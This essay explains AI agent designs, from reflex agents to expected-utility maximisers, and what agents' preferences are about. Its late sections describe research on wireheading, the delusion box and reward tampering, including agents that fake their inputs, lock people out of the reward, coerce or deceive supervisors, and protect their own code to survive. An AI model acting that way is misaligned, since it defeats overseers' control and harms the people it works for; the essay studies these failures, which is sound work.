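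An agent that responds only to its current percept can be described by three functions. The first gives the percept that each state of the world produces, the second, *action*, gives the agent's response, and the third, *do*, gives the state that results. A hysteretic agent, named after the physicists' term for systems whose behaviour depends on their past, also has a set *I* of internal states. A fourth function, *internal* : *I* × *P* → *I*, updates these states, where *P* is the set of percepts. The agent's response depends on both its internal state and its percept, so *action* becomes a function from *I* × *P* to the set of actions *A*. The two kinds of agent correspond roughly to simple and model-based reflex agents, respectively. Neither definition includes a ranking of outcomes. The function *do* describes the consequences of actions, but it is part of the theorist's description of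 the world, and the agent need not have access to it.

### The lookup table

A designer could in principle do without rules and store the whole agent function:

```
history = empty
at every step:
    add percept to history
    do the action that table gives for history
```

With a big enough table, this program could reproduce any behaviour that depends on what a system has perceived, including a grandmaster's chess. If there are |*P*| possible percepts and the agent receives *T* of them in its lifetime, the table needs |*P*| + |*P*|² + … + |*P*|ᵀ rows. For chess, Russell and Norvig estimate at least 10¹⁵⁰ rows. For driving, they assume one camera that delivers about 27 megabytes a second. An hour of this is roughly 800 billion bits, and every extra bit doubles the number of possible sequences, so the table for an hour's driving has roughly 10 to the power of 250 billion rows. The observable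 universe contains fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms, so none of these tables would fit in it, not even the one for the two-square vacuum world, whose number of rows has 603 digits.

Even if the table could be stored, nobody would have time to write it, and no agent could learn all the entries from experience. When a table is small enough to build, the designer has no guidance about what to put in it. Russell and Norvig compare such a table to the printed tables of square roots that engineers used until the 1970s, which a five-line program has replaced. They see the task of AI as finding similarly short programs for intelligent behaviour in general.

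The longer vacuum program chooses its actions by a stored scoring rule. If we copied all of those actions into the table, the table would behave exactly as the program does. Preferences would have shaped every entry, but neither they nor the scoring rule would be stored in the table.

### When a built-in assumption fails

A compact set of rules, whether designed or evolved, works only because it relies on assumptions about the environment. Sterelny calls an environment informationally transparent when simple cues correspond reliably to the things that matter to an organism. A fixed rule does well in such an environment but can do badly once the cues stop being reliable. For example, Spurrett notes that candles were an evolutionary novelty that misled many moths.

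Russell and Norvig give the example of a dung beetle, which digs a nest, lays its eggs, and then fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If someone takes the ball away during the trip, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest without it. Evolution has in effect built in the assumption that a beetle keeps any ball it picks up. The vacuum robot that stops when both squares are clean can fail in the same way. If its model assumes that clean squares stay clean even though children are around to dirty them, it will stay on B indefinitely, cleaning B whenever necessary, while A stays dirty. The memoryless robot that shuttles between the squares would have gone back and found the dirt.

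The sphex wasp, which supposedly rechecks her burrow for as long as an entomologist keeps moving her prey, is much weaker evidence. The philosopher Fred Keijzer, in *The Sphex Story* (2013), traced the anecdote to observations that the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre published in 1879. Fabre moved one wasp's cricket about forty times, and she checked the burrow every time, but wasps from another colony dragged the prey straight in after two or three repetitions. Later studies also had mixed results, and Keijzer concluded that endless repetition is not the standard behaviour. The textbook's claim that the sphex cannot learn that her plan is failing is therefore too strong, at least for some sphex wasps. The story is still a fair description of a program with fixed rules and no learning, which would repeat the check every time the prey was moved.

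### What rules alone can achieve

According to *Intelligent Agents*, most AI researchers considered reflex agents, even those with internal state, too simple to be of much use. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, was one of those who questioned this view.

In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986), Brooks built a robot's behaviour in layers, each connecting sensors to motors. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third made it head for distant places. A higher layer could override signals in a lower one, but the lower layers kept running. A robot crossing a room would therefore still swerve around a person who stepped in front of it, without needing a map of the room or a plan.

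Herbert, a later robot from Brooks's laboratory, collected empty drink cans from people's offices. Brooks described how it worked in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). One behaviour drove the robot towards anything shaped like a table. It sent no message to the rest of the system, but near a table a second behaviour was more likely to find something shaped like a can and turn the robot to face it. When the robot stopped moving, the arm reached out. Each behaviour responded to a situation that the others had brought about. Herbert had no plan to fetch a can, although it looked from outside as if it did, and it did not rank a tidy office above an untidy one. People had done the planning when they worked out how the behaviours would combine.

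Dennett (1995), in *Cog as a Thought Experiment*, reports that the roboticist Maja Mataric said, while showing a video of her robots moving through a laboratory together, "They're flocking, but that's not what they think they're doing." Dennett took the robots as an example of systems that behaved successfully without representing, or needing to represent, what they were doing. Competence is therefore a poor guide to whether a system has preferences. Herbert was far more capable than the longer vacuum program, but only the vacuum program has preferences.

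### Where something like a preference appears

Textbook designs go straight from rules to goals. The philosopher David Papineau proposed a more gradual sequence for animals in *The Evolution of Means-End Reasoning* (2001). In the table, *C* is a condition the creature can detect, *D* is a drive such as hunger, and *R* is a response. A small animal that eats passing food can illustrate most of the steps.

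| Creature | How it acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single-response creature | Do *R* | Opens and shuts its mouth all the time |
| Opportunist | If *C*, do *R* | Shuts its mouth when it detects food |
| Needer | If *C* and *D*, do *R* | Does so only when it is short of food |
| Chooser | If *C* and *D*, do *R*, provided *D* is the dominant need | Eats or drinks, depending on which it needs more |
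| Learner | As the chooser does, with responses that experience has shown to bring reward | Comes to eat in places where it has found food before |

The thermostat and the three-line vacuum program are opportunists. The robot with a memory is also an opportunist, because its record only adds to the conditions its rules can match.

A needer acts on a need as well as a condition, like a fish that feeds only when it is hungry. Even if we grant that it represents food, it does not rank food against anything else. One might still attribute the first preferences to needers, since Papineau argues in *Human Minds* that a drive represents an outcome because its biological purpose is to produce behaviour that leads to that outcome. On his view, if a hungry animal has an inborn tendency to do *B* in condition *C* because its ancestors got food that way, the tendency itself represents the fact that *B*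 in *C* will produce food. This is a generous notion of representation. A vacuum robot that returns to its charger when its battery is low also acts on a condition and a need, and it seems natural to treat the low battery as just another condition.

Choosers are the first kind of agent to rank their actions. A thirsty animal might see both a watering hole and a predator. Drinking and fleeing differ in their benefits and in the energy, time and risk they involve. Spurrett argues that preferences evolved to deal with such problems. He defines a preference as an internal state that ranks the available actions, given what the animal can detect about the world and itself. The ranking has to put water and safety on a common scale so that the animal can trade one off against the other.

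An animal can give one need priority over another without comparing them. If it always flees before it drinks, an ordered list of rules fully explains its behaviour, since a reflex program already takes the first rule that fits. But if the animal chooses by comparing how thirsty it is with how near the predator is on one scale, an internal ranking helps determine what it does. That ranking is at least close to a preference in the narrow sense. Whether it is one depends on what the animal ranks. If drives represent outcomes, as Papineau thinks, it ranks outcomes, and otherwise it ranks only responses.

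Spurrett also argues that an animal could have preferences without a world model, citing model-free reinforcement learning, such as Q-learning, as evidence. He cautions that researchers often give such systems information that an animal would have to work out. A program that learns chess this way, for example, normally receives the exact position and does not have to tell a bishop from a pawn by sight. Still, his argument makes it hard to treat a world model as what separates systems with preferences from systems without them. The last vacuum robot in the table of scores is roughly the opposite case, since it has a model but no preferences.

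The steps probably don't divide animals very neatly. Spurrett points out that a creature might have detailed preferences about food yet switch between foraging and other activities without consulting any preferences. He thinks some insects plausibly have preferences in his sense. In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) mentions the common warning that evolution is a branching process, not a ladder, but he also asks whether some especially important inventions might fall into a natural order.

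Even agents that learn may be unable to combine what they have learned. Papineau imagines a primate that shakes apple trees when it is hungry and throws apples at predators when it is threatened. If a predator appears and there are no apples on the ground, the primate will not shake a tree, because only hunger triggers shaking. This is true whether the two habits are inborn or learned through reward. *The Evolution of Means-End Cognition* (Papineau 2001) proposed that animals only use means that they or their ancestors have used before. *Human Minds* rejects a very similar claim because of Pavlov's dogs. A dog that has heard a bell before each meal will go to the feeding place when the bell rings, although neither the dog nor its ancestors ever gained anything by approaching a bell. The dog has combined two pieces of information, that the bell means food and that approaching food leads to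 eating.

Because this kind of inference is limited, so is what a badly set priority can do. A chooser that puts thirst too far above safety will drink while the predator approaches, and may well be killed. But it already drank before, and because it can't link one means to another, it is unlikely to discover a new way to get water.

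## Agents that choose by goals or utilities

Papineau's primate shakes trees for food and throws apples at predators, but it never shakes a tree to get something to throw. A goal-based agent could work out that shaking the tree would give it apples to throw, because it predicts the results of its possible actions and picks one that leads to a state it is trying to reach. It can therefore use any means that its world model connects to the goal, even one that neither it nor its designer has tried.

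### Testing predictions against a goal

*Intelligent Agents* illustrates the difference between reflex and goal-based agents with a taxi following another car. The reflex taxi has a rule to brake when the car ahead's brake lights come on. The goal-based taxi has the goal of not hitting other cars and a model in which a car with its brake lights on usually slows down. It predicts the result of each available action, finds that only braking avoids a collision, and brakes.

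On an ordinary day the two taxis behave alike, but they can differ when circumstances change. If the brake lights on the car in front are broken, the reflex taxi's rule never applies, but the goal-based taxi can still predict a collision from the shrinking gap. If it starts to rain, the goal-based taxi updates its estimate of how well its brakes work, which changes every decision that depends on braking. Someone would have to rewrite many of the reflex taxi's rules to get the same effect.

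A goal-based program can use the same record and model as a model-based reflex agent, with a search in place of the rules:

```
state = initial guess
last_action = none
at every step:
    state = update(state, last_action, percept, model)
    for each plan (a sequence of available actions):
        result[plan] = predict(state, plan, model)
    choose a plan whose result meets the goal
    last_action = first action in that plan
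    do last_action
```

Suppose the vacuum robot starts on A with both squares dirty, and its goal is for both to be clean. It can move left, move right or suck, so there are three plans of one step, nine of two steps and 27 of three steps. If it checks the shortest plans first, the first 12 all fail. Of the next 27, only the plan to suck, move right and suck again meets the goal. Checking every plan soon takes a lot of computation, since there are about 3.5 billion plans of 20 steps. Much AI research on search and planning is about finding good plans without checking every possible one.

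If the owner also wants the robot to finish on A, only the goal has to change. The same search then rejects every three-step plan and finds two four-step plans that work. Similarly, a passenger can send a goal-based taxi somewhere else by naming a new destination. A reflex taxi's rules about where to turn work for only one destination, so a designer would have to replace them all.

A goal amounts to a two-level ranking, with the states that meet it above all others. The agent holds this ranking and uses it to choose, so it has preferences in the narrow sense. Poole and Mackworth, in *Agent Design Space*, distinguish achievement goals, which must be true in some final state, from maintenance goals, which must be true in every state the agent passes through. Their delivery robot might have the achievement goal of getting coffee to Sam and the maintenance goal of not hurting anyone on the way.

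### Expected utility

Sorting outcomes into only success and failure is often too coarse. The vacuum robot's two successful plans were to suck, move right, suck and move left, or to move right, suck, move left and suck. Both end with the robot on A and the floor clean, so they satisfy the goal equally. But under the original scoring of one point per clean square per step, the first plan earns six points and the second earns four.

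A utility-based agent has a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. Russell and Norvig describe this function as an internal version of the performance measure. If the two agree, an agent that maximises its expected utility will also be rational by the external performance measure. Russell and Norvig give two kinds of case in which goals are inadequate. In the first, goals such as speed and safety conflict, and the agent has to trade them off. In the second, the agent can aim for several goals but cannot be certain of achieving any of them, so it has to weigh how likely each one is against how much it matters.

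The expected utility of an action *a* is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

*EU*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*),

where the sum is over all the outcomes *o* that might follow from *a*.

Suppose a taxi is choosing between two routes to a station. The motorway takes 20 minutes with probability 0.9 and 60 minutes, if there is a jam, with probability 0.1. The back roads always take 25 minutes. If each minute lowers utility by one unit, the motorway has an average utility of −(0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60) = −24, which is better than the back roads' −25.

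But the passenger has a train to catch, and arriving after more than 30 minutes is as bad as 30 extra minutes of travel. A jam now counts as 90 minutes, which raises the motorway's average to 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 90 = 27. The taxi therefore takes the back roads, although the roads are the same as before. Any penalty above ten minutes would change its choice.

A goal-based agent would choose less well here. Both routes can get the passenger to the station, so that goal gives no reason to prefer either. If the goal is to arrive within 30 minutes, only the back roads are certain to meet it, so a planner that insists on certainty will take them even when the passenger hardly minds being late.

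The same calculation can give the taxi a reason to find out more before it acts, without anyone writing a rule about traffic reports. If it could check for a jam first, it would take the motorway when the road was clear and the back roads otherwise, for an average of 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 25 = 20.5 minutes. That is 4.5 minutes less than always taking the back roads, so a traffic report is worth a wait of up to 4.5 minutes, if the wait does not make the passenger late. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the mathematician I. J. Good proved more generally in 1967 that an agent that maximises expected utility will always seek free evidence that may bear on its decision, provided it updates its beliefs by the standard rule of probability theory.

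### What the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem proves

An agent's preferences may not be measurable in this way. If the numbers only record an order, their averages are meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, which average 3, with an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5, which average 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, which is higher than the first's.

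The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out in 1944 when such averages do make sense. They considered preferences over lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. (A certain outcome is a lottery with only one prize.) Their theorem uses four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent ranks at least one of them as high as the other. If it does so in both directions, it is indifferent.
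- Transitivity: if *B* is at least as good as *A*, and *C* is at least as good as *B*, then *C* is at least as good as *A*.
- Continuity: if *B* ranks between *A* and *C*, there is some probability *p* for which the agent is indifferent between *B* and a lottery that gives *A* with probability *p* and *C* otherwise.
- Independence: if *B* is at least as good as *A*, then a lottery that gives *B* with probability *p* and *C* otherwise is at least as good as one that gives *A* with probability *p* and *C* otherwise.

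An agent's preferences over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes satisfy these axioms if and only if the agent ranks the lotteries by their expected utility under some utility function *u*. This function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which are also the only differences between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* starts from a slightly different set of six axioms and sketches how to construct the utility scale. The best outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. For any outcome in between, the agent considers a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. The outcome's utility is the value of *p* at which the agent is indifferent between the outcome and the gamble.

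Before the penalty is added, the taxi's best outcome is a 20-minute trip and its worst is a 60-minute trip. The back roads take a certain 25 minutes, and their utility is 0.875 because the taxi is indifferent between them and a gamble with a 0.875 chance of the best outcome. The motorway offers a 0.9 chance of the best outcome, so its utility is 0.9 and the taxi chooses it. With the penalty, the taxi would need a chance of about 0.93 to accept the gamble, so it chooses the back roads. This example calculates the indifference point from known costs, whereas the theorem derives utilities from the agent's choices between gambles.

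The theorem shows only that someone could describe the agent's preferences as if it maximised a utility function. It does not show that the agent calculates anything. A set of fixed rules might produce the same choices, as with the two vacuum programs.

The theorem also doesn't restrict what an agent can want. A taxi that ranked a 60-minute trip above a 20-minute one could satisfy all four axioms. The utilities can't be compared between agents either. Two people who rank every lottery identically may still differ in how much they care, since one may find the best outcome wonderful and the other may find it only the least bad. The theorem also takes the probabilities as given. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage gave another set of axioms from which one can derive both an agent's utilities and its degrees of belief.

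The theorem also assumes the axioms, and whether a rational agent has to satisfy them is a separate question. Transitivity has the simplest defence. An agent that ranks *B* at least as high as *A*, *C* at least as high as *B*, and *A* above *C* will swap *A* for *B*, swap *B* for *C*, and then pay to get *A* back. It ends up where it started but with less money, and a trader could repeat this cycle, known as a money pump, indefinitely.

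Continuity implies that people would accept some chance of death for ten dollars. They do accept one when they cross the road to pick up a ten-dollar bill they have dropped, so continuity is more plausible than it first looks.

Independence is harder to defend. The economist Maurice Allais devised choices that lead many people to violate it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a person draws one of 100 tickets.

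| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *L*₁ | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| *L*₂ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| *L*₃ | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| *L*₄ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people choose *L*₂ over *L*₁, because it guarantees them $2,400, and *L*₃ over *L*₄, because they might well win nothing in either case. No utility function can represent both choices, because the first requires 0.34*u*(2,400) to be greater than 0.33*u*(2,500) + 0.01*u*(0), and the second requires it to be smaller. Independence rules out this pair of choices because the last column is the same for both lotteries in each choice and so should make no difference.

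Poole and Mackworth also report an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman on a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the experimenters described a programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble. When they described it as letting 400 people die, only 22% did. Poole and Mackworth conclude that another theory describes people better, but they still use expected utility to design machines. They argue that a good description of how people choose need not be a good design for an artificial agent. This argument is persuasive for the disease experiment, where only the wording differs, but less so for Allais's lotteries, where many people who violate independence do not seem irrational.

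### Incomplete preferences

An agent has incomplete preferences if, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call such a pair a preferential gap. Their example is a person choosing between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

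Slightly improving one option distinguishes a preferential gap from indifference. Someone exactly indifferent between the two countries would choose the second if it offered an extra hundred dollars, while someone with a preferential gap might find the choice just as hard as before.

Poole and Mackworth defend completeness by arguing that an agent must act, and that by acting it at least implicitly prefers one outcome to another. This argument works if a preference is just a tendency to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, most philosophers and decision theorists take preferences to be judgments that explain choices, and many of them think a rational person need not have a judgment about every pair of options. Most decision theorists accept a weaker requirement, that it should be possible to fill the gaps in a person's preferences without violating the other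 conditions. A machine can also have gaps, in the narrow sense of preference used here. It might store a partial ranking and pick at random when the ranking doesn't cover a pair of options, and those random picks would not be evidence of a hidden preference.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has argued that gaps in an agent's preferences make it vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers a new book to a torn copy of it, but has a preference gap between a concert ticket and either copy. An agent that starts with the new book might swap it for the ticket, and then the ticket for the torn copy, since it has no preference against either trade. It would then be worse off by its own ranking.

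Zhi-Xuan and colleagues endorse a reply from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who argues that the agent can protect itself by never accepting anything it ranks below an option it has already turned down. Having given up the new book, it would then refuse the torn one. Gustafsson's argument assumes that a rational choice depends only on what lies ahead. Thornley's rule breaks this principle because the agent's response to the torn book depends on what it used to own. Whether that makes the agent irrational is still in dispute, but for predicting how machines will behave, it matters more that such a rule is possible and would work. A program can easily keep a list of the options it has turned down, so the threat of exploitation does not by itself force an advanced system to have complete preferences.

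### Expected utility as a standard

Completeness is only part of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' case. They argue against the common assumption in AI alignment research that sufficiently advanced systems will behave as if they maximise expected utility and that researchers should therefore design and analyse them as expected utility maximisers.

One of their objections is that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can make choices that fully comply with the axioms in a reasonable amount of time. An agent with limited resources must then either maximise its utility function only approximately, or comply with the axioms but no longer serve that function even approximately. The problem doesn't arise for simple choices, such as a taxi comparing two routes. The objection shows that real systems will fall short of the standard, but not that they will fall far short.

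They also argue that the standard gives little information about what an agent will do. Even a system that does nothing maximises some utility function, such as one that gives a score of 1 to the exact history in which it does nothing and 0 to every other history. Predicting that a system will seek power or resist correction requires further assumptions about which utility functions it might have. This is a strong objection to drawing conclusions from the theorem alone, but it is much weaker for a system like the taxi, whose utility function is a component that an engineer can inspect. An engineer who sees that the taxi adds up minutes and a penalty for lateness, and picks the option with the lowest average total, can rule out a great deal of behaviour.

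Expected utility theory takes an agent's basic preferences as given and provides no way to judge whether they are acceptable. For example, it does not determine how to value the lives of animals or when a democracy may give up some equality for efficiency.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that designers could build systems with incomplete preferences instead of a single ranking that covers everything. One of their reasons is that such systems could represent people's preferences more faithfully. If people have not decided between two kinds of career or society, a system with a complete ranking might steer them towards one anyway. They also hope that incomplete preferences could make a system safer to shut down, but concede that nobody yet knows how to engineer them at scale.

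These are good reasons to doubt that intelligence inevitably leads to expected utility maximisation. But utility-based agents still matter, because engineers can choose to build them.

### Agents that learn

So far the rules, models, goals and utilities have come from a designer. *Intelligent Agents* divides a learning agent into four parts. The performance element, which earlier sections treated as the whole agent, takes in percepts and selects actions. The critic judges how well the agent is doing by a fixed standard, and the learning element uses this feedback to modify the performance element. The problem generator suggests actions that may not be the best given what the agent knows, but could teach it something.

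In the textbook's example, a taxi makes a quick left turn across three lanes of traffic, and its critic observes other drivers swearing. The learning element then forms a rule that this was a bad action and adds the rule to the performance element. The problem generator might suggest testing the brakes on different road surfaces.

The agent needs a critic to judge its percepts against a standard, because percepts alone do not show whether it is doing well. A chess program may perceive that it has checkmated its opponent, but without a standard it cannot tell that this is better than being checkmated. Like the performance measure, the standard lies outside the agent, and the agent must not be able to change it.

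The problem generator prevents the agent from settling too early on a mediocre action. In the game described earlier, grabbing earned 1 point at once, while waiting led to a room where opening earned 10. A learner that happened to grab first would estimate the value of grabbing at 0.5 and the value of waiting at zero. If it always took the action with the higher estimate, it would keep grabbing forever.

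Agents of any of the other designs can also learn, because learning can change any component. A reflex taxi can learn a rule about left turns. A goal-based taxi can learn how quickly it stops on a wet road by comparing its predictions with what happens, so it needs no outside standard for this. A utility-based taxi can also learn what to value. Passengers may leave no tip after a rough ride, and if the outside standard counts lost tips as bad, the taxi can learn to give violent manoeuvres a lower utility.

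We therefore cannot tell whether a system has preferences from the fact that it learns. The taxi that learned a rule about left turns is still following a rule. The critic's standard affected which rule the taxi learned, much as a designer's wishes affect the rules the designer writes, but the taxi does not consult that standard at the junction.

### Ladders and dimensions

Russell and Norvig's four designs seem to build on one another, adding first memory and a model, then a goal, then utilities. *A quantifiable information-processing hierarchy provides a necessary condition for detecting agency* sorts systems by how much their processing of inputs changes over time. Its first class consists of memoryless systems that map inputs directly to outputs, and its second consists of systems whose internal states give them memory. These two classes resemble simple and model-based reflex agents,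 although a planner can have memory too.

Alignment researchers have also discussed a longer list, loosely inspired by Dennett, which grades algorithms by the evidence behind their choices:

| Level | How the algorithm selects an action |
|---|---|
| 1 | It does what worked for its ancestors |
| 2 | It does what worked for itself in the past |
| 3 | It does what worked for similar individuals in similar situations |
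| 4 | It does what worked when it imagined various plans |
| 5 | It also learns from experience how to think, such as how many plans to consider |
| 6 | It also acquires ways of thinking by imitation, or by imagining how well they would work |

Each level requires more computation but lets an agent succeed in a wider range of situations. A single agent may use several levels. For example, a person might plan how to brush their teeth the first few times and then do it out of habit.

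The fourth level of the list combines goal-based and utility-based agents, a distinction the textbook treats as important. The list also has a separate level for imitation, which the textbook's ladder lacks. The biggest difference is that learning takes up several levels of the list, whereas Russell and Norvig treat it as an addition to any design. The list is probably the better account of how flexible behaviour could develop, but the textbook's treatment is better for describing a particular machine. Engineers can build a planner that never learns, such as the longer vacuum program, and it would be odd to say that it reached the fourth level by passing through the second and third.

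Poole and Mackworth do without a ladder. Their *Agent Design Space* has ten dimensions:

| Dimension | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Modularity | Flat, modular, hierarchical |
| Planning horizon | None, finite, indefinite, infinite |
| Representation of the world | States, features, individuals and relations |
| Computational limits | Perfect or bounded rationality |
| Learning | Knowledge given or learned |
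| Sensing | World fully or partially observable |
| Effects of actions | Deterministic or random |
| Preference | Goals or complex preferences |
| Other agents | None, adversaries, many |
| Interactivity | Reasons before acting, or while acting |

If every combination were possible, there would be 6,912 kinds of agent. Poole and Mackworth warn that the dimensions interact, so one cannot simply consider them separately. For instance, when the effects of actions are uncertain, an agent may have to weigh a small chance of a very desirable outcome against a larger chance of a less desirable one, and it cannot do this with goals alone.

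A single ladder of agent types combines properties that the dimensions separate. Moving from a reflex agent to a goal-based one changes both the planning horizon and the preferences, but these can vary independently. Of two taxis with the same utility function, one might look only one junction ahead while the other plans a whole day's work, and a mistake in the function could make them behave very differently.

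The preference dimension has values for goals and utilities, but none for systems without preferences. *Foundations of Computational Agents* places eleven kinds of system on the ten dimensions. Two have goals, eight have utilities, and one, a hierarchical controller that does not plan, has neither. Anyone using these dimensions to identify which systems have preferences needs to add a third value for systems that have none.

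The last dimension in the table complicates every classification in this section. An agent can do all its reasoning before it acts by using a utility function to work out the best action for every situation and storing the answers. It then works like the lookup table copied from the longer vacuum program, and changing the utility function does not affect its behaviour unless something recomputes the answers.

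## What an agent's preferences are about

Two robots that both maximise expected utility can behave very differently if one scores the state of the floor and the other scores what its dirt sensor reports. Suppose the planning vacuum robot gives itself a point for every step at which its sensor reads "clean". It starts on square A, which is clean, while square B is dirty. Moving to B could not raise its score and would risk a "dirty" reading, so the robot stays on A and earns 1,000 points, the maximum. The designer's measure, which counts clean squares at each step, also gives this 1,000 points, but a robot that moved to B and cleaned it would have earned 1,999.

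### Four things to have preferences about

An essay called *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* sorts agents by what their utility functions take as input. "Cartesian" refers to Descartes's separation of mind from matter: the agent is on one side of a boundary and its environment is on the other. The essay distinguishes four kinds of thing. Environmental states (*E*) lie outside the boundary, internal states (*I*) lie inside it, and observations (*O*) and actions (*A*) cross it in opposite directions. Four maps connect them, where Δ*X* means the set of probability distributions over *X*:

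- *observe* : *E* → Δ*O* gives what the sensors would pick up in each state of the environment;
- *orient* : *O* × *I* → Δ*I* gives the agent's new internal state after an observation;
- *decide* : *I* → Δ*A* gives the agent's action in each internal state;
- *execute* : *E* × *A* → Δ*E* gives the effect of each action on the environment.

The agent maximises the expected value of Σ *U*(*x*ₜ, *t*), where *x*ₜ is whatever it values at step *t*. How *U* depends on *t* determines how much later steps count.

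| Utility depends on | The essay's example | A vacuum robot of this kind gets a point for |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental states | An agent that maximises the number of paperclips | Each clean square |
| Observations | An agent that wants a perfect virtual reality | Each "clean" reading |
| Internal states | An agent that wants only inner peace | Each step at which its record has both squares as clean |
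| Actions | An agent that wants only to twitch | Each time it sucks |

If these agents gained more power over their surroundings, they would use it in different ways. The essay's paperclip maximiser observes the world only through a monitor and acts only through a keyboard and mouse, but its utility is the number of paperclips in the universe. A picture of a billion paperclips on the monitor adds nothing to its utility. With more power, it would turn more of its surroundings into paperclips. It would also have a reason to keep its sensors accurate, since a false count could lead it to make fewer.

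The virtual-reality agent would use extra power to build a simulation that gives it the observations it ranks highest. After that, it would care about the outside world only where something could interrupt the simulation, such as a power cut or a person who could unplug it. The agent that wants inner peace could change its internal states directly, as people do with drugs. If it cares about later time steps, it would then have a reason to protect whatever keeps it peaceful.

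More power would make no difference to the twitching agent. The essay defines it as an agent with no sensors or memory that chooses only whether to twitch and cares only about the present step. A version that also valued future twitches would have a reason to keep its motor working.

Preferences can also combine these inputs. A question-answering system might value different answers to different questions, so its utility depends on both its internal state and its action.

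"Wireheading" is a common name for an agent stimulating its own reward instead of doing its task. The name comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres pressed a lever and neglected to eat. According to *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, the term conflates two kinds of agent, those that value observations and those that value internal states. Both kinds act correctly by their own preferences. The designer made the mistake of giving them the wrong ones, for example by building a cleaning robot that values a sensor reading rather than a clean floor.

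### The delusion box

In reinforcement learning, the agent receives the reward as part of its input. An agent that maximises this reward therefore has preferences about its observations, whatever its designers meant the reward to represent.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau worked out what happens when such an agent can alter its own input. They imagined a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent. The environment produces an observation *o*ᵉ, the box applies a function *d*, and the agent receives *d*(*o*ᵉ). At first the box changes nothing, but at each step the agent can choose a new *d* along with its ordinary action.

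Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, the agent thinks that a box exists with probability *P*, and honest work yields an average reward of *r* per step if there is one. Trying to use the box is worth at least *P*, because the agent can set the reward to 1 if the box exists. Ignoring the box is worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), which assumes that work yields the full reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once *P* is greater than 1/(2 − *r*), if not before. This threshold is two-thirds when honest work yields 0.5 and about 91% when it yields 0.9. A higher reward for honest work delays the switch but doesn't prevent it, since an agent that explores enough can become almost certain that the box exists.

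Ring and Orseau compared this agent with three others. An agent whose goal is to bring about certain observations also uses the box, because faking them is quicker. One that tries to predict its next input programs the box to produce something predictable. An agent that seeks knowledge doesn't keep using the box, because it learns nothing from inputs it wrote itself. Orseau said in a MIRI interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function that an agent cannot satisfy by faking its input. Knowledge-seeking is of limited help to designers, who usually want a machine to do something other than learn.

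An agent that uses a delusion box may still be harmful. The reward maximiser needs to overwrite only the reward, so it can still see everything else. Ring and Orseau then allowed the environment to change the agent's code. In a simplified case, they argued that a reward maximiser with a delusion box does best by acting like an agent whose only aim is to survive. It already has the maximum reward, so all it can lose is the code that keeps the reward at the maximum.

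Their agents are idealised, with no limit on computation, and they argue for most of their results rather than proving them. But an agent with limited computation also has a motive to tamper with its input if it values that input, can change it, and can discover that it can.

### What an agent might corrupt

A delusion box alters everything the agent perceives, but an agent could interfere at other points between the world and its reward. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, go through these points one by one. At each they ask whether the designer could have got something wrong from the start ("misspecification") and whether the agent could change it afterwards ("corruption"). These are some of their hypothetical examples of corruption:

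| What the agent corrupts | Example |
|---|---|
| Reward signal | A program that administers a computer system finds the variable that affects its reward, raises it, and encrypts the system so that nobody can lower it |
| Reward function | A machine that gets wireless updates writes its own update, which always gives the maximum reward |
| Its own observations | A surveillance system rewarded for low crime blacks out its cameras |
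| The person who gives the reward | A machine gives its supervisor a drug that makes people approve of anything |
| What that person observes | A machine adds stories about its successes to the supervisor's news feed |
| Training data | A program that runs a city by residents' online feedback submits feedback approving of itself |

An agent that maximises its reward signal can still coerce people into rewarding it when the reward channel is secure. Everitt and Hutter imagine a household robot whose owner rewards it with a remote control that works only with the owner's fingerprint and sends encrypted signals. Instead of tampering with the remote control, the robot takes the owner's vinyl records hostage and breaks one whenever the reward is below the maximum. For such an agent, any history with the maximum reward at every step is optimal, however the agent brought it about.

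### Judging plans by the present reward function

A designer can change what the agent maximises instead of guarding the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses several ways to do this. By the paper's definition, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. The paper uses diagrams in which arrows show possible causal links. Changing the reward function can be an instrumental goal only if a chain of arrows runs from the agent's action through its reward function to its reward, and even then it may not be one.

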